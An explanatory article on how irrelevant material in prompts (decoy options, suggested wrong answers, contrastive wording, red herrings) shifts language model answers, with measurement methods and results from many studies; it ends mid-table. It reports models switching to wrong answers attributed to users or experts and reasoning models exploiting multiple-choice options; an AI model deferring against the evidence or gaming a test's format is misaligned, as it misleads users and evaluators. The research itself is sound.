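# How irrelevant alternatives and contrastive wording change the answers of reasoning models

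## What makes an alternative in a prompt irrelevant, and how is its effect measured?

An irrelevant alternative is an option that appears in a question but doesn't change the correct answer or the ranking of the other options. Language models sometimes answer differently when a prompt contains such material. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that adding one irrelevant sentence to grade-school arithmetic problems sharply reduced accuracy. Later experiments have used other kinds of material, harder problems and newer models, including ones that reason at length before answering.

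A small problem can illustrate the main forms. An office will print 600 pages this month. Plan A costs £10 a month plus 2p a page, and Plan B costs £4 a month plus 4p a page. Which plan is cheaper this month? Plan A comes to £22 and Plan B to £28, so Plan A is cheaper. None of the changes below alters this answer.

| Version | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Decoy | A third option: "Plan C costs £5 a month plus 5p a page." |
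| Lure | An added remark: "I think it's Plan B." |
| Contrastive framing | A new final question: "Is Plan A more expensive than Plan B this month?" |
| Red herring | An added detail: "The printer cost £180 and its tray holds 250 sheets." |

A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Plan C has a higher fee and a higher page price than Plan B, so nobody who can have B should want C. The comparison with Plan A is less obvious, because C has the lower fee.

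A lure is a specific wrong answer that the prompt names or suggests. It can come from a true statement, not only from a false one or a user's opinion. In *MisleadQA*, a set of 959 multiple-choice questions, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) take their lures from real facts about a neighbouring case. For example, if the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the lure is the wage a year later.

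Contrastive framing sets one possibility against another ("more or less", "A rather than B") without changing the facts. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 comparisons of two people's spending, time or actions and put "more", "less" or "equal" in either the question or a remark beside it.

A red herring is a passage that looks relevant to a problem but is not needed to solve it and does not change its answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) used a similar definition and inserted such passages into sixty graduate microeconomics problems.

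A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. For the printing problem, those steps are two multiplications, two additions and a comparison, none of which uses Plan C or the price of the printer. One would therefore expect a model that works through the steps to ignore the extra material. Akimitsu calls this the natural expectation and predicts from it that models that reason by default should lose less accuracy to a red herring than models that do not.

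To check the prediction, we need to know whether a model actually reasoned, and we can't tell that from its name. Akimitsu found a separate stream of reasoning text in 17 of 38 models under default settings. Another 16 reasoned only when asked, and 5 had no reasoning mode. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that offered it, and Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran their main tests with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the methods of these two studies can be applied to reasoning models more safely than their numerical results.

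### The test of irrelevance and its hard cases

Material is irrelevant if a competent solver with full information would answer identically with and without it. The full-information condition matters when the material is false. Wang and colleagues pair each question with two misleading sentences that support the same wrong answer. In their example about the 2015 minimum wage, one sentence correctly states the 2016 wage, and the other falsely gives that figure as the 2015 wage. Someone who knows the 2015 wage would ignore both sentences, but someone who has only the prompt should ignore the first and could reasonably believe the second. When Wang and colleagues tried an instruction to answer only from applicable context, the response it prescribed for the false sentence was the wrong answer.

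They tested six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on questions that each had answered correctly without context. The models switched to the lure in 29.3% of cases with the true sentence and 75.4% with the false one. At least part of the larger figure is deference to a source, which many users want, so counting all of it as distraction would be a mistake.

A user who mentions a possibility may also be giving evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, as the standard for how far a model's belief should move. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the same idea to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, and counts a shift towards the user's belief as a fault when it is larger than the evidence in the user's remark justifies.

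In the printing problem, suppose a solver gives Plan A a 60% chance of being cheaper, and a user who is right about such choices 70% of the time names Plan B. The chance that A is cheaper falls to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 39%, so switching to B is reasonable. A solver who has done the sum and is 99% sure of A ends at about 98% and should keep that answer. The same remark can therefore be evidence to a solver who is guessing and only a distraction to one who can work out the answer. If a question is far beyond a model's ability, a changed answer is weak evidence that something irrelevant swayed the model.

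A broader objection is that people in conversation expect what they are told to be relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice included "Be relevant" among the maxims he thought speakers expect one another to follow. In an example of his from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone says they are low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner. The driver assumes the station is open, since otherwise the reply would have no point. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, whose account appears beside Grice's in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), make the stronger claim that an utterance carries a presumption that it is worth the effort of processing. On this view, a reader who looks for a use for the printer's price is following the rules of conversation, which the person who added it to the question broke. *Evaluating VQA in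 Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) applies the point to questions about images, defining a question as no longer cooperative once someone adds information that doesn't change the answer.

The objection justifies a model spending a few steps on the printer's price, or asking why the user brought it up. It does not justify the answer "Plan B", because adding £180 to both bills still leaves Plan A £6 cheaper. People also stop presuming that every detail is relevant when they expect distractors, as students do in exams. Nor does the objection apply to gibberish, yet models still changed some of their answers when Zhang and colleagues put random strings of letters in front of benchmark questions. The objection is strongest for lures in a user's own voice, because such a remark may really be advice.

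### The paired test

To measure the effect, researchers ask the same question with and without the irrelevant material and compare the answers. If the answer changes, that is called a flip, whether the new answer is better or worse. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to CheckList, a 2020 method that tests language software by making changes that should not affect its output.

Pairing helps because questions vary widely in difficulty. In Akimitsu's set, the models solved the easiest clean problem on 98.7% of attempts and the hardest on 0.3%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the particular questions in a test, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. A paired comparison can remove much of the data noise, but not the prediction noise, and so reveal differences several times smaller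 than an unpaired comparison can.

The experimenter establishes the correct answer before adding anything, then checks that the addition hasn't changed it. Both versions of an Akimitsu problem share one verified answer and one worked solution. Wang and colleagues vary only the context, keeping the question, the options and their order the same. Pairs of human annotators audited 150 of their items, and both annotators approved 149. Scoring must also be checked. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that much of the sensitivity reported for text-writing models comes from incorrectly matching free-text replies to the listed answers. The contrastive version of the printing problem is prone to this error because the right reply is "no", but a careless script will look for "Plan A".

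**Repeating the runs.** A language model normally draws each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is, and at zero the model takes the likeliest word. Akimitsu ran every version five times at temperature zero, on the ground that a single call is a noisy measurement. Zhang and colleagues, at temperature one, ran each clean question twenty times and each of ten irrelevant contexts twice, which also makes twenty. With *K* runs per version, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) computes the flip rate over every pair of runs:

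flip rate = (1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *b*ⱼ]

Here *a*ᵢ is the *i*-th answer to the clean prompt, *b*ⱼ is the *j*-th answer to the altered one, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

Running each version of a question once is not enough to measure the effect of a red herring. Suppose a model picks Plan A, the correct answer, in 70% of runs and Plan B in the rest, and the red herring makes no difference. Two single runs then give different answers with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the experimenter sees about 42 flips on 100 such questions. Now suppose the red herring has a large effect, lowering the chance of a correct answer to 50% on half the questions and raising it to 90% on the other half. The harder questions produce about 25 flips and the easier ones about 17, so the total is again 42, and average accuracy is still 70%. The experimenter cannot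 distinguish the two cases from single runs, but can with twenty runs per version. In the second case, scores on the altered questions gather around 10 and 18 out of 20, while scores on the clean questions gather around 14.

**Finding the noise floor.** The noise floor is the number of flips that occur when the identical prompt is run again. Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate it, and it differs widely between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten identical reruns at temperature zero of four models that judged other models' answers. The share of items that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Anthropic's Haiku to between 5% and 10% for its Sonnet 4.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), also about model judges, the average was 14%, and temperature zero cut flips by 43% to 79%. Judging is a different task from solving problems, so these figures can't serve as the noise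 floor for a mathematics test, but they do show that each experiment has to measure its own.

Two clean runs give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. *Exact on Paper* (2026) recommends at least three because, among three restarts of one system on the same requests, the most similar pair differed on 0.74% of items and the least similar pair on 1.83%.

An average of absolute changes is also above zero when there is no real effect, because chance increases and decreases do not cancel. At a true rate of 70%, two batches of twenty runs differ by about 12 percentage points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues correct for this in their measure of instability, which is the average absolute change in the chance of a correct answer. They repeatedly redraw a mock clean group and mock altered groups from the same clean runs and compute the score as if the groups were real. They then subtract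 the average mock score from the measured instability.

Wang and colleagues keep only questions that a model answers correctly without context. This isolates harm, but it hides changes from wrong answers to right ones and lets in lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 items, they also required a correct answer under three orders of the options. Only 62% of the qualifying questions met this stricter rule, and the share on which the true but misplaced sentence switched the model's answer to the lure fell from 27.7% to 18.4%.

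A red herring makes the prompt longer, and length itself influences answers. Zhang and colleagues varied their gibberish from 10 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Just ten tokens affected some answers, and longer passages generally had larger effects. To isolate the effect of a passage's content, an experimenter needs a third version of the prompt with filler of equal length, which could be random letter strings. Akimitsu's red herrings added a median of 37 words to problems of 226 words, but there was no filler version for comparison, so the measured loss combines the effects of content and length.

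Contrastive framing needs a different control, a neutral rewording, because models may react to any paraphrase. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made meaning-preserving changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and reported results separately for typos, padding characters, added context and paraphrase. Paraphrase had little effect on the open-weight models, whose average accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.8 points. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.0 points with paraphrase and 4.0 with added context. For a model like that, comparing "more" with "less" without a neutral paraphrase could make a general sensitivity to rewording look like an effect of the contrast. The added context in *Brittlebench* consists of personas, emotional phrases and explanations, with no extra option or suggested wrong answer, so its figures don't measure sensitivity to irrelevant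 alternatives.

### Questions without a correct answer

Many of the choices people put to a model have no single correct answer. If the office does not know how many pages it will print, one manager may reasonably prefer the low fee and another the low page price. Suppose a model recommends Plan A when only A and B are listed, but Plan B once Plan C is added. Neither recommendation is wrong by itself, but the two are inconsistent if one accepts the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are listed. Showing this inconsistency takes repeated runs, because a model that is nearly indifferent between A and B will switch between them even when C is absent.

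Shafiei and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because its answers are either right or wrong. Earlier studies of framing had mostly used opinions and evaluations, where a changed answer is open to interpretation. If two people spend the same amount and a model answers "more" because the question contained that word, the answer is an error, and the experimenter can also record the direction of the error.

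## Does adding an option that should not matter change which option a model picks?

Adding an option changed the choices of several language models tested in 2023 and 2024, and it shifted the probabilities of a commercial decision model in October 2026. None of these systems reasoned at length before answering. The evidence about reasoning models comes mainly from exam-style questions in which experimenters removed or replaced options instead of adding one.

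The usual standard for judging such changes is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. In Luce's model, each option *i* has a fixed positive strength *v*ᵢ, and the chance of choosing it from a list *S* is its share of the total strength:

P(*i* | *S*) = *v*ᵢ / Σⱼ *v*ⱼ, where the sum runs over every option *j* in *S*

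The odds between A and B are then *v*ᴀ/*v*ʙ on any list that contains both.

Suppose the office in the printing example doesn't know how many pages it will print, and a model recommends Plan A in half of its runs and Plan B in the other half. When the office adds the decoy, Plan C, the model recommends A in 36% of runs, B in 54% and C in 10%. The odds of A against B have fallen from 0.50/0.50 = 1 to 0.36/0.54 = 0.67. Under Luce's axiom, the odds would have stayed at 1, so with C at 10%, A and B would have had 45% each.

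B's share has also risen with Plan C on the list. This violates regularity, the weaker condition that adding an option never raises the chance of choosing an existing one. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that all random utility models satisfy regularity. In these models, how much a chooser likes each option varies from one occasion to the next, and the chooser picks whichever they like best at the time. Adding Plan C could lead the chooser to pick C on some occasions when they would have picked B, but it could not lead them to pick B when they would have picked A.

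Breaking Luce's axiom is not always a mistake. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Luce's axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so the commuter would choose each of the three options a third of the time, and would drive less only because a bus came in a second colour. It makes more sense for the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the two buses, but that doubles the odds of car against red bus, which breaks the axiom.

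| Case | Shares before | Shares after | Odds unchanged? | Regularity holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.45, B 0.45, C 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Blue bus added | Car 0.50, red 0.50 | Car 0.50, red 0.25, blue 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Decoy added | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.36, B 0.54, C 0.10 | No | No |

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found the decoy pattern in people in 1982. Their participants chose between two products, each better than the other on one attribute. A second condition added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product (the target) but not the other (the competitor). People chose the target more often with the decoy present. This is surprising because a new option usually takes customers from the options it most resembles, and the decoy most resembles the target.

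Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, list later demonstrations in policy and hiring choices, and in monkeys and frogs. They also cite two failures to replicate it in 2014. Huber and his co-authors replied that the effect reappears when experimenters keep the main features of the original design.

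### Decoy tests on language models

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted the 1982 design to frying pans, phones, cars and houses. One prompt offers a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. If the second phone is the target, the decoy might cost 25% more and have the same rating. They tested every order of the options. Their bias score is the share of answers that choose the target with the decoy present minus the share without it. A positive score means that adding the decoy raised the target's share, which violates regularity.

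| Model | Target is the dearer product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (untuned) | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-003 (tuned) | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (untuned) | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (untuned) | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 (tuned) | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Developers trained the tuned models further to follow instructions, in some cases using human ratings of their answers. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that this tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases, but their decoy results support this less clearly than their results on two other biases. The untuned DaVinci model nearly always picked the last option, whatever that option was. Averaged over all orders, a model that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score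 of −0.17. When the tuned version scores close to zero, it may only have stopped favoring the last option.

Flan-T5's score of −0.18 has another explanation. Without a decoy, the model chose the more expensive product almost every time, so its score could hardly rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, it sometimes chose the decoy. GPT-4 gives the clearest evidence of an attraction effect, but only when the target was the more expensive product. Its prompts began with an unrelated sample question, because without one the model sometimes declined to choose.

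Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter filling six jobs, from welder to social psychologist. Each job required two qualifications, which the prompt described as equally important. For a nursing post, the target had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the competitor had the reverse. The decoy had two years and five, which is worse than the target on both but better than the competitor on patient care. The models saw the candidates in all six orders and replied with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 100 times per order, while for GPT-3.5 the experimenters read the probabilities of the letters.

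The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, and the average effect was larger with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, but GPT-4 favoured the target there too once the experimenters gave the decoy the same degree as the target. In one ordering for the nursing job, adding the decoy took GPT-4 from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it. That case is extreme because both models also tended strongly to pick particular positions or letters, so the main comparison averages over orders.

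Details unrelated to the job mattered too. When the experimenters gave the candidates genders by writing "his" or "her", the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to pick the target only if the two had the same gender. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the attraction effect by sending a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

Adding a long warning to the prompt did not significantly change the average bias in either model. The warning explained the decoy effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any who were worse than another on every qualification. The test covered only six jobs, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or even reversed the bias for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but slightly increased it for other jobs.

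These models are now old, but newer, more capable models may still show the effect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions from psychology experiments, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and the more advanced models answered these more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

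The other six questions concerned preferences, and the more advanced models gave more human and less rational answers to them. One question offers $1,000 and then a choice between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. A second version offers $2,000 and then a choice between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same in both versions, but most people take the certain gain in the first and gamble in the second. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

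Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, which fits Itzhak and colleagues' claim about tuning. A choice between products with no best answer is also a matter of preference, so the attraction effect might persist in stronger models. But results on gambles may not carry over to decoys. Although the paper is recent, its newest models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and none is a reasoning model.

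*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) provides the closest evidence on shopping choices by reasoning models, from a smaller experiment with three products at a time. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 98 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 79 for DeepSeek R1. Being first on the list lowered it by 32 and 37 points. List position should not matter either, but its effect doesn't show whether adding a third product changes the choice. Decoys are most likely to matter when the real options are closely matched, and here the ratings decided so many choices that a decoy could have changed few of them.

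*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses decoys in purchases of new products, but it tests whether a model imitating a particular person predicts that person's choice. A model could do well on this test by reproducing the attraction effect in people who show it, so success would not mean that the model ignores decoys.

### A decision model with a growing list of options

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made the most precise measurement of how an added option shifts the odds, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial service that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev is not a reasoning model, because it doesn't generate text and so writes no chain of reasoning. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials before the first measurement, then made almost 300,000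 calls.

Jev sorted messages to a bank, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories by topic. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev rated highest. The experimenters started with only A and B, then added one of five options: a label from an unrelated field, a random label from the same set, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They measured the change in the log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), in nats, on the 647 texts where both labels had received at least 5%. A shift of 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and a shift of 1 nat by about 2.7. In the printing example, Plan C shifted the log-odds by 0.41 nats.

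Because Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, Rajput and colleagues ran each list twice and computed

*y* = Δ*L*² − (*n*₃² + *n*₂²)/2

where Δ*L* is the shift in log-odds, and *n*₃ and *n*₂ are the differences between repeat runs of the three-option and two-option lists. If noise is the only cause of the shift, *y* averages zero. The square root of its average gives the typical size of the real shift.

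Every kind of added option changed the odds. On the two main sets, the bank messages and assistant requests, the typical shift ranged from 0.20 nats for unrelated or random labels to 0.52 for a paraphrase, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. The unrelated labels shifted the odds even though they received at most 0.1% of the probability. Longer lists distorted the odds more. With 255 options, mostly from unrelated fields, the typical shift was about 1 nat, which could move a 70% probability as low as about 46% or as high as about 86%.

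The final choice was more stable than the odds. Among the bank messages, adding an option that was not a paraphrase changed the top label in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with about 1% for repeating the same call. Accuracy stayed close to 85.5%. With 255 options, it fell only to 81.4% when the extra labels came from other fields, and to 83.9% when they came first from the same set. Extra options would therefore matter little to a user who needs only the best label, but they could change the decisions of one who acts whenever a probability passes 70%.

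Rajput and colleagues found no attraction effect in Jev. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer B took probability from B and moved the odds towards the correct answer A by 0.10 nats, whereas attraction would have moved them towards B. This shift in the odds violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A label similar to A had no detectable effect when it came last on the list. However, a similar label is not a decoy in the 1982 sense, because it isn't worse than B in every respect, and they did not test options that were. It is also unknown whether Jev violates regularity, because they did not test whether adding an option can raise the probability of an existing one.

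The paraphrase took nearly all of its share from the original wording of B, as the blue bus takes passengers from the red bus. Before the paraphrase was added, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49, but the probability fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase received about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, while a perfect substitute would have received half. This was the largest shift in the experiment, but it is easier to justify than the small shifts caused by unrelated labels.

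Adding up to 128 other questions to the same call had no measurable effect, changing the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost entirely removed the dependence on the list of options, but choosing the option with the strongest "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary method.

In an exploratory comparison, the experimenters listed the same options in a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model, and measured the probability it gave each label. Adding one option typically shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, which in most conditions was more than twice the shift in Jev's odds. Like Jev, Qwen didn't reason before answering, so it is uncertain how much written reasoning would have reduced these shifts.

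### Reasoning models and questions with a correct answer

In a multiple-choice exam question, the irrelevant alternatives are the wrong options listed, not wrong answers suggested in the wording of the question. A solver who can work out the answer doesn't need the list, but one who can't may still learn from it, because one of the options is normally right.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from this information. They tested 27 models, including o3 and several versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, on 15 benchmarks. Each model answered questions with and without a list of options. Since guessing alone helps when there is a list, they defined exploitation as

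*E* = (*A*ₘ − 1/*k*) − *A*ꜰ × (*k* − 1)/*k*

where *A*ₘ is accuracy with *k* options and *A*ꜰ is accuracy without them. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options and 90% with four. Guessing on the questions it couldn't answer would have brought it to 70%, so its exploitation is 20 percentage points.

Reasoning models generally exploited the options more than other models. Working out an approximate answer and choosing the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Some of the information was in the options themselves. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, every reasoning model did better than the best non-reasoning model, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 13 points above chance.

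The experimenters then replaced one option with "No other option is correct", their version of "none of the above". It replaced the right answer in 25% of the questions, so it was correct in only those. With the question still hidden, reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and the other models 30.1%. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models more often treated the task as a trick question and "none of the above" as the usual answer to such questions.

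A list of answers without a question could reasonably be taken for a trick, so that figure doesn't establish a general bias toward "none of the above". Raman and colleagues also tested models with the question visible. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrongly chose "none of the above" only 6% of the time when a correct answer was listed, and chose it only 58% of the time when the correct answer was missing. With the question visible, this model's more common error was to pick a wrong answer when it should have rejected them all.

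Listing options can also make a model's answers worse. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. One of the benchmarks they used, HiToM, consists of stories in which characters move objects and sometimes lie about it. The questions ask where an object is, or where one character thinks another believes it to be, with up to four layers of belief. A question can list fifteen containers as options. The researchers removed the list and had the models name the container themselves.

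| Model | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.549 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.481 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.557 | 0.510 |

The two Qwen3 rows are the most informative because they come from the same model with reasoning on and off. Gong and colleagues read the reasoning text and concluded that the list distracted the model from following the story. With the list, the model looked for a justification for each container instead of tracing the events in order, as it did without the list.

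Another possible explanation is that the list of options lowered accuracy largely by making the reasoning too long. The experimenters limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length at which such a limit would cut a response off. A model that checks fifteen containers one by one may run out of tokens before it answers. In a separate test, the experimenters stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy with the options present rose to 0.706, higher than its score without them.

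Gong and colleagues also tried hiding the options from a model until it had to answer. Accuracy improved on HiToM but not on two other theory-of-mind benchmarks, where the questions are more open. One question is why a child smiles at another in a playground. Many answers fit the story, so a model that reasons without seeing the options can settle on a sensible answer that isn't listed. The options matter for questions like this because they determine which of several reasonable answers counts as correct.

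## Does naming a wrong answer pull the model towards it?

Language models often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that the prompt names, and how often depends on the source the prompt gives for it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) found that four models abandoned a correct answer for a particular wrong option 41% of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen it, and 12.5% of the time when told that most people who had seen the question had chosen it. Extended reasoning was off in both cases. The effect was much smaller in the best-known test on reasoning models, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), where a question suggesting a wrong number raised DeepSeek R1's error rate on mathematics problems from about 1.5% to 3%.

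A decoy makes a neighbouring option look better, while a lure names one wrong answer, so with a lure researchers can count how often the model gives that answer as well as how often it errs. The two counts are the same in the printing problem, because Plan B is the only wrong answer, but they can differ when there are more options. The extra errors should be concentrated on the named answer if the model is adopting the suggestion, and spread over all the wrong options if the remark merely confuses it.

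### The lure rate

The lure rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the named wrong answer, counted only over questions it answers correctly without the lure:

lure rate = (1/|*B*|) Σ 1[*a*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ], where the sum runs over every question *i* in *B*

*B* is the set of questions the model gets right on the clean prompt, *a*ᵢ is its answer to question *i* when the prompt includes the lure, and *ℓ*ᵢ is the wrong answer the lure names.

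Without the restriction to *B*, the count includes questions on which the model would have chosen the wrong option anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra found that GPT-5.4 chose the named wrong option in 21.4% of its replies, but in only 10.1% of those where it had first answered correctly. Their measure is nearly the same as the lure rate, except that it also leaves out replies from which they could not read a valid option.

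Lucky guesses still enter *B*, and a model that was guessing gives up its answer more easily.

### Statements that support the wrong answer

*MisleadQA* (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) draws its questions from three sources: US minimum-wage records, questions whose answers depend on a time or place, and documents about different people or things that share a name. Each question has five options: the correct answer, the lure, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information". Condition S adds the true statement about a neighbouring case, and condition F adds the false statement that supports the same lure. The models replied with a single letter, without reasoning first.

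| Model | Correct without context (of 959) | Lure rate, true statement (S) | Lure rate, false statement (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 388 | 18.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 454 | 17.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 512 | 24.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 445 | 26.1% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 494 | 16.4% | 77.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 463 | 72.8% | 76.7% |
| Average | | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Average without OLMo | | 20.6% | 75.1% |

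OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the average in condition S. Leaving it out lowers that average by about 9 percentage points but barely changes the average in condition F. It switched almost as often for a true statement about the wrong case as for a false one about the right case. Among the Qwen3 models, the largest had the highest lure rate in both conditions, although each model's rate comes from its own set of questions.

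When the models left the correct answer, they usually chose the lure, as one would expect if they were adopting it. In condition S, they kept the correct answer on 56.8% of questions, moved to the lure on 29.3%, chose "Insufficient information" on 12.2%, and chose one of the other two wrong answers on only 1.7%. Those two answers were also plausible, since they were real values for neighbouring cases, but no statement in the prompt supported them.

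The lure rate also varied widely around the average, depending on the source of the questions. In condition S, it was 7.6% on questions that depend on a place and 73.6% on questions about people or things with the same name. A fact about a namesake may be easy to mistake for a fact about the right person, but Wang and colleagues note that the sources also differ in content and wording.

On the sample of 200 questions, the lure rate fell when each model was scored only on questions it had answered correctly under three orders of the options. It fell by about a third in condition S, where the statement was true but misplaced, and from 71.1% to 55.3% in condition F, where the statement was false. Averaged over the three orders for the five models other than OLMo, the lure rate on these questions, meaning the share of consistently correct answers that the statement overturned, was 9.5% in condition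 S and 56.3% in condition F.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models, in a separate request, whether each statement applied to the case in the question. The true statement in condition S named its own year, place or subject, yet the models recognised only 62.4% of the time that it did not apply. The lure rate was 66.1% when a model had wrongly judged the statement applicable, and still 20.3% when it had judged correctly. Because the models judged and answered in separate requests, a model may have noticed the mismatch when asked about it directly but missed it while answering. OLMo again stands out, with a lure rate of 62.3% on statements it had correctly judged not to apply, against 6.9% to 18.8% for the others.

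In a final set of prompts, the models also saw a sentence stating the correct answer. With that sentence present, the lure rate for the true statement fell to 0.9%, but for the false statement it fell only to 21.0%. The rate for the false statement was 3.9% when the correct sentence came first and 38.1% when the false one did. Both sentences came after the question and the options, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being nearer to the question. Systems that search for documents and paste them into a prompt in order of rank face this risk whenever a false passage ranks first.

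### Claims about what someone else answered

The statements in *MisleadQA* offer the model a fact. Ravikiran and Vohra offered no fact at all, only a claim that somebody had picked a particular option. They took 1,000 exam-style questions in each of five languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu) and put each question to the models in eleven versions:

- a neutral version, with nothing added
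- a version with a filler sentence saying that the question came from an evaluation set
- four versions attributing a wrong option to a subject expert, to most people, to a student or to another AI assistant
- three versions attributing it to a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time
- two versions attributing the correct option to an expert or to most people

For each question, Ravikiran and Vohra drew one wrong option at random and used it in all seven misleading versions, so a difference between versions can't come from one wrong option being more tempting than another. The four models answered each version once at temperature zero, for a total of 220,000 replies. Ravikiran and Vohra disabled extended reasoning in the models that offered it, and they say their results measure answers given without reasoning.

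The table gives the share of valid replies that moved to the named wrong option after a correct neutral answer.

| Source of the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Most people | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| Student | 5.4% | 14.5% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
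| Source correct 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| Source correct 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| Source correct 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

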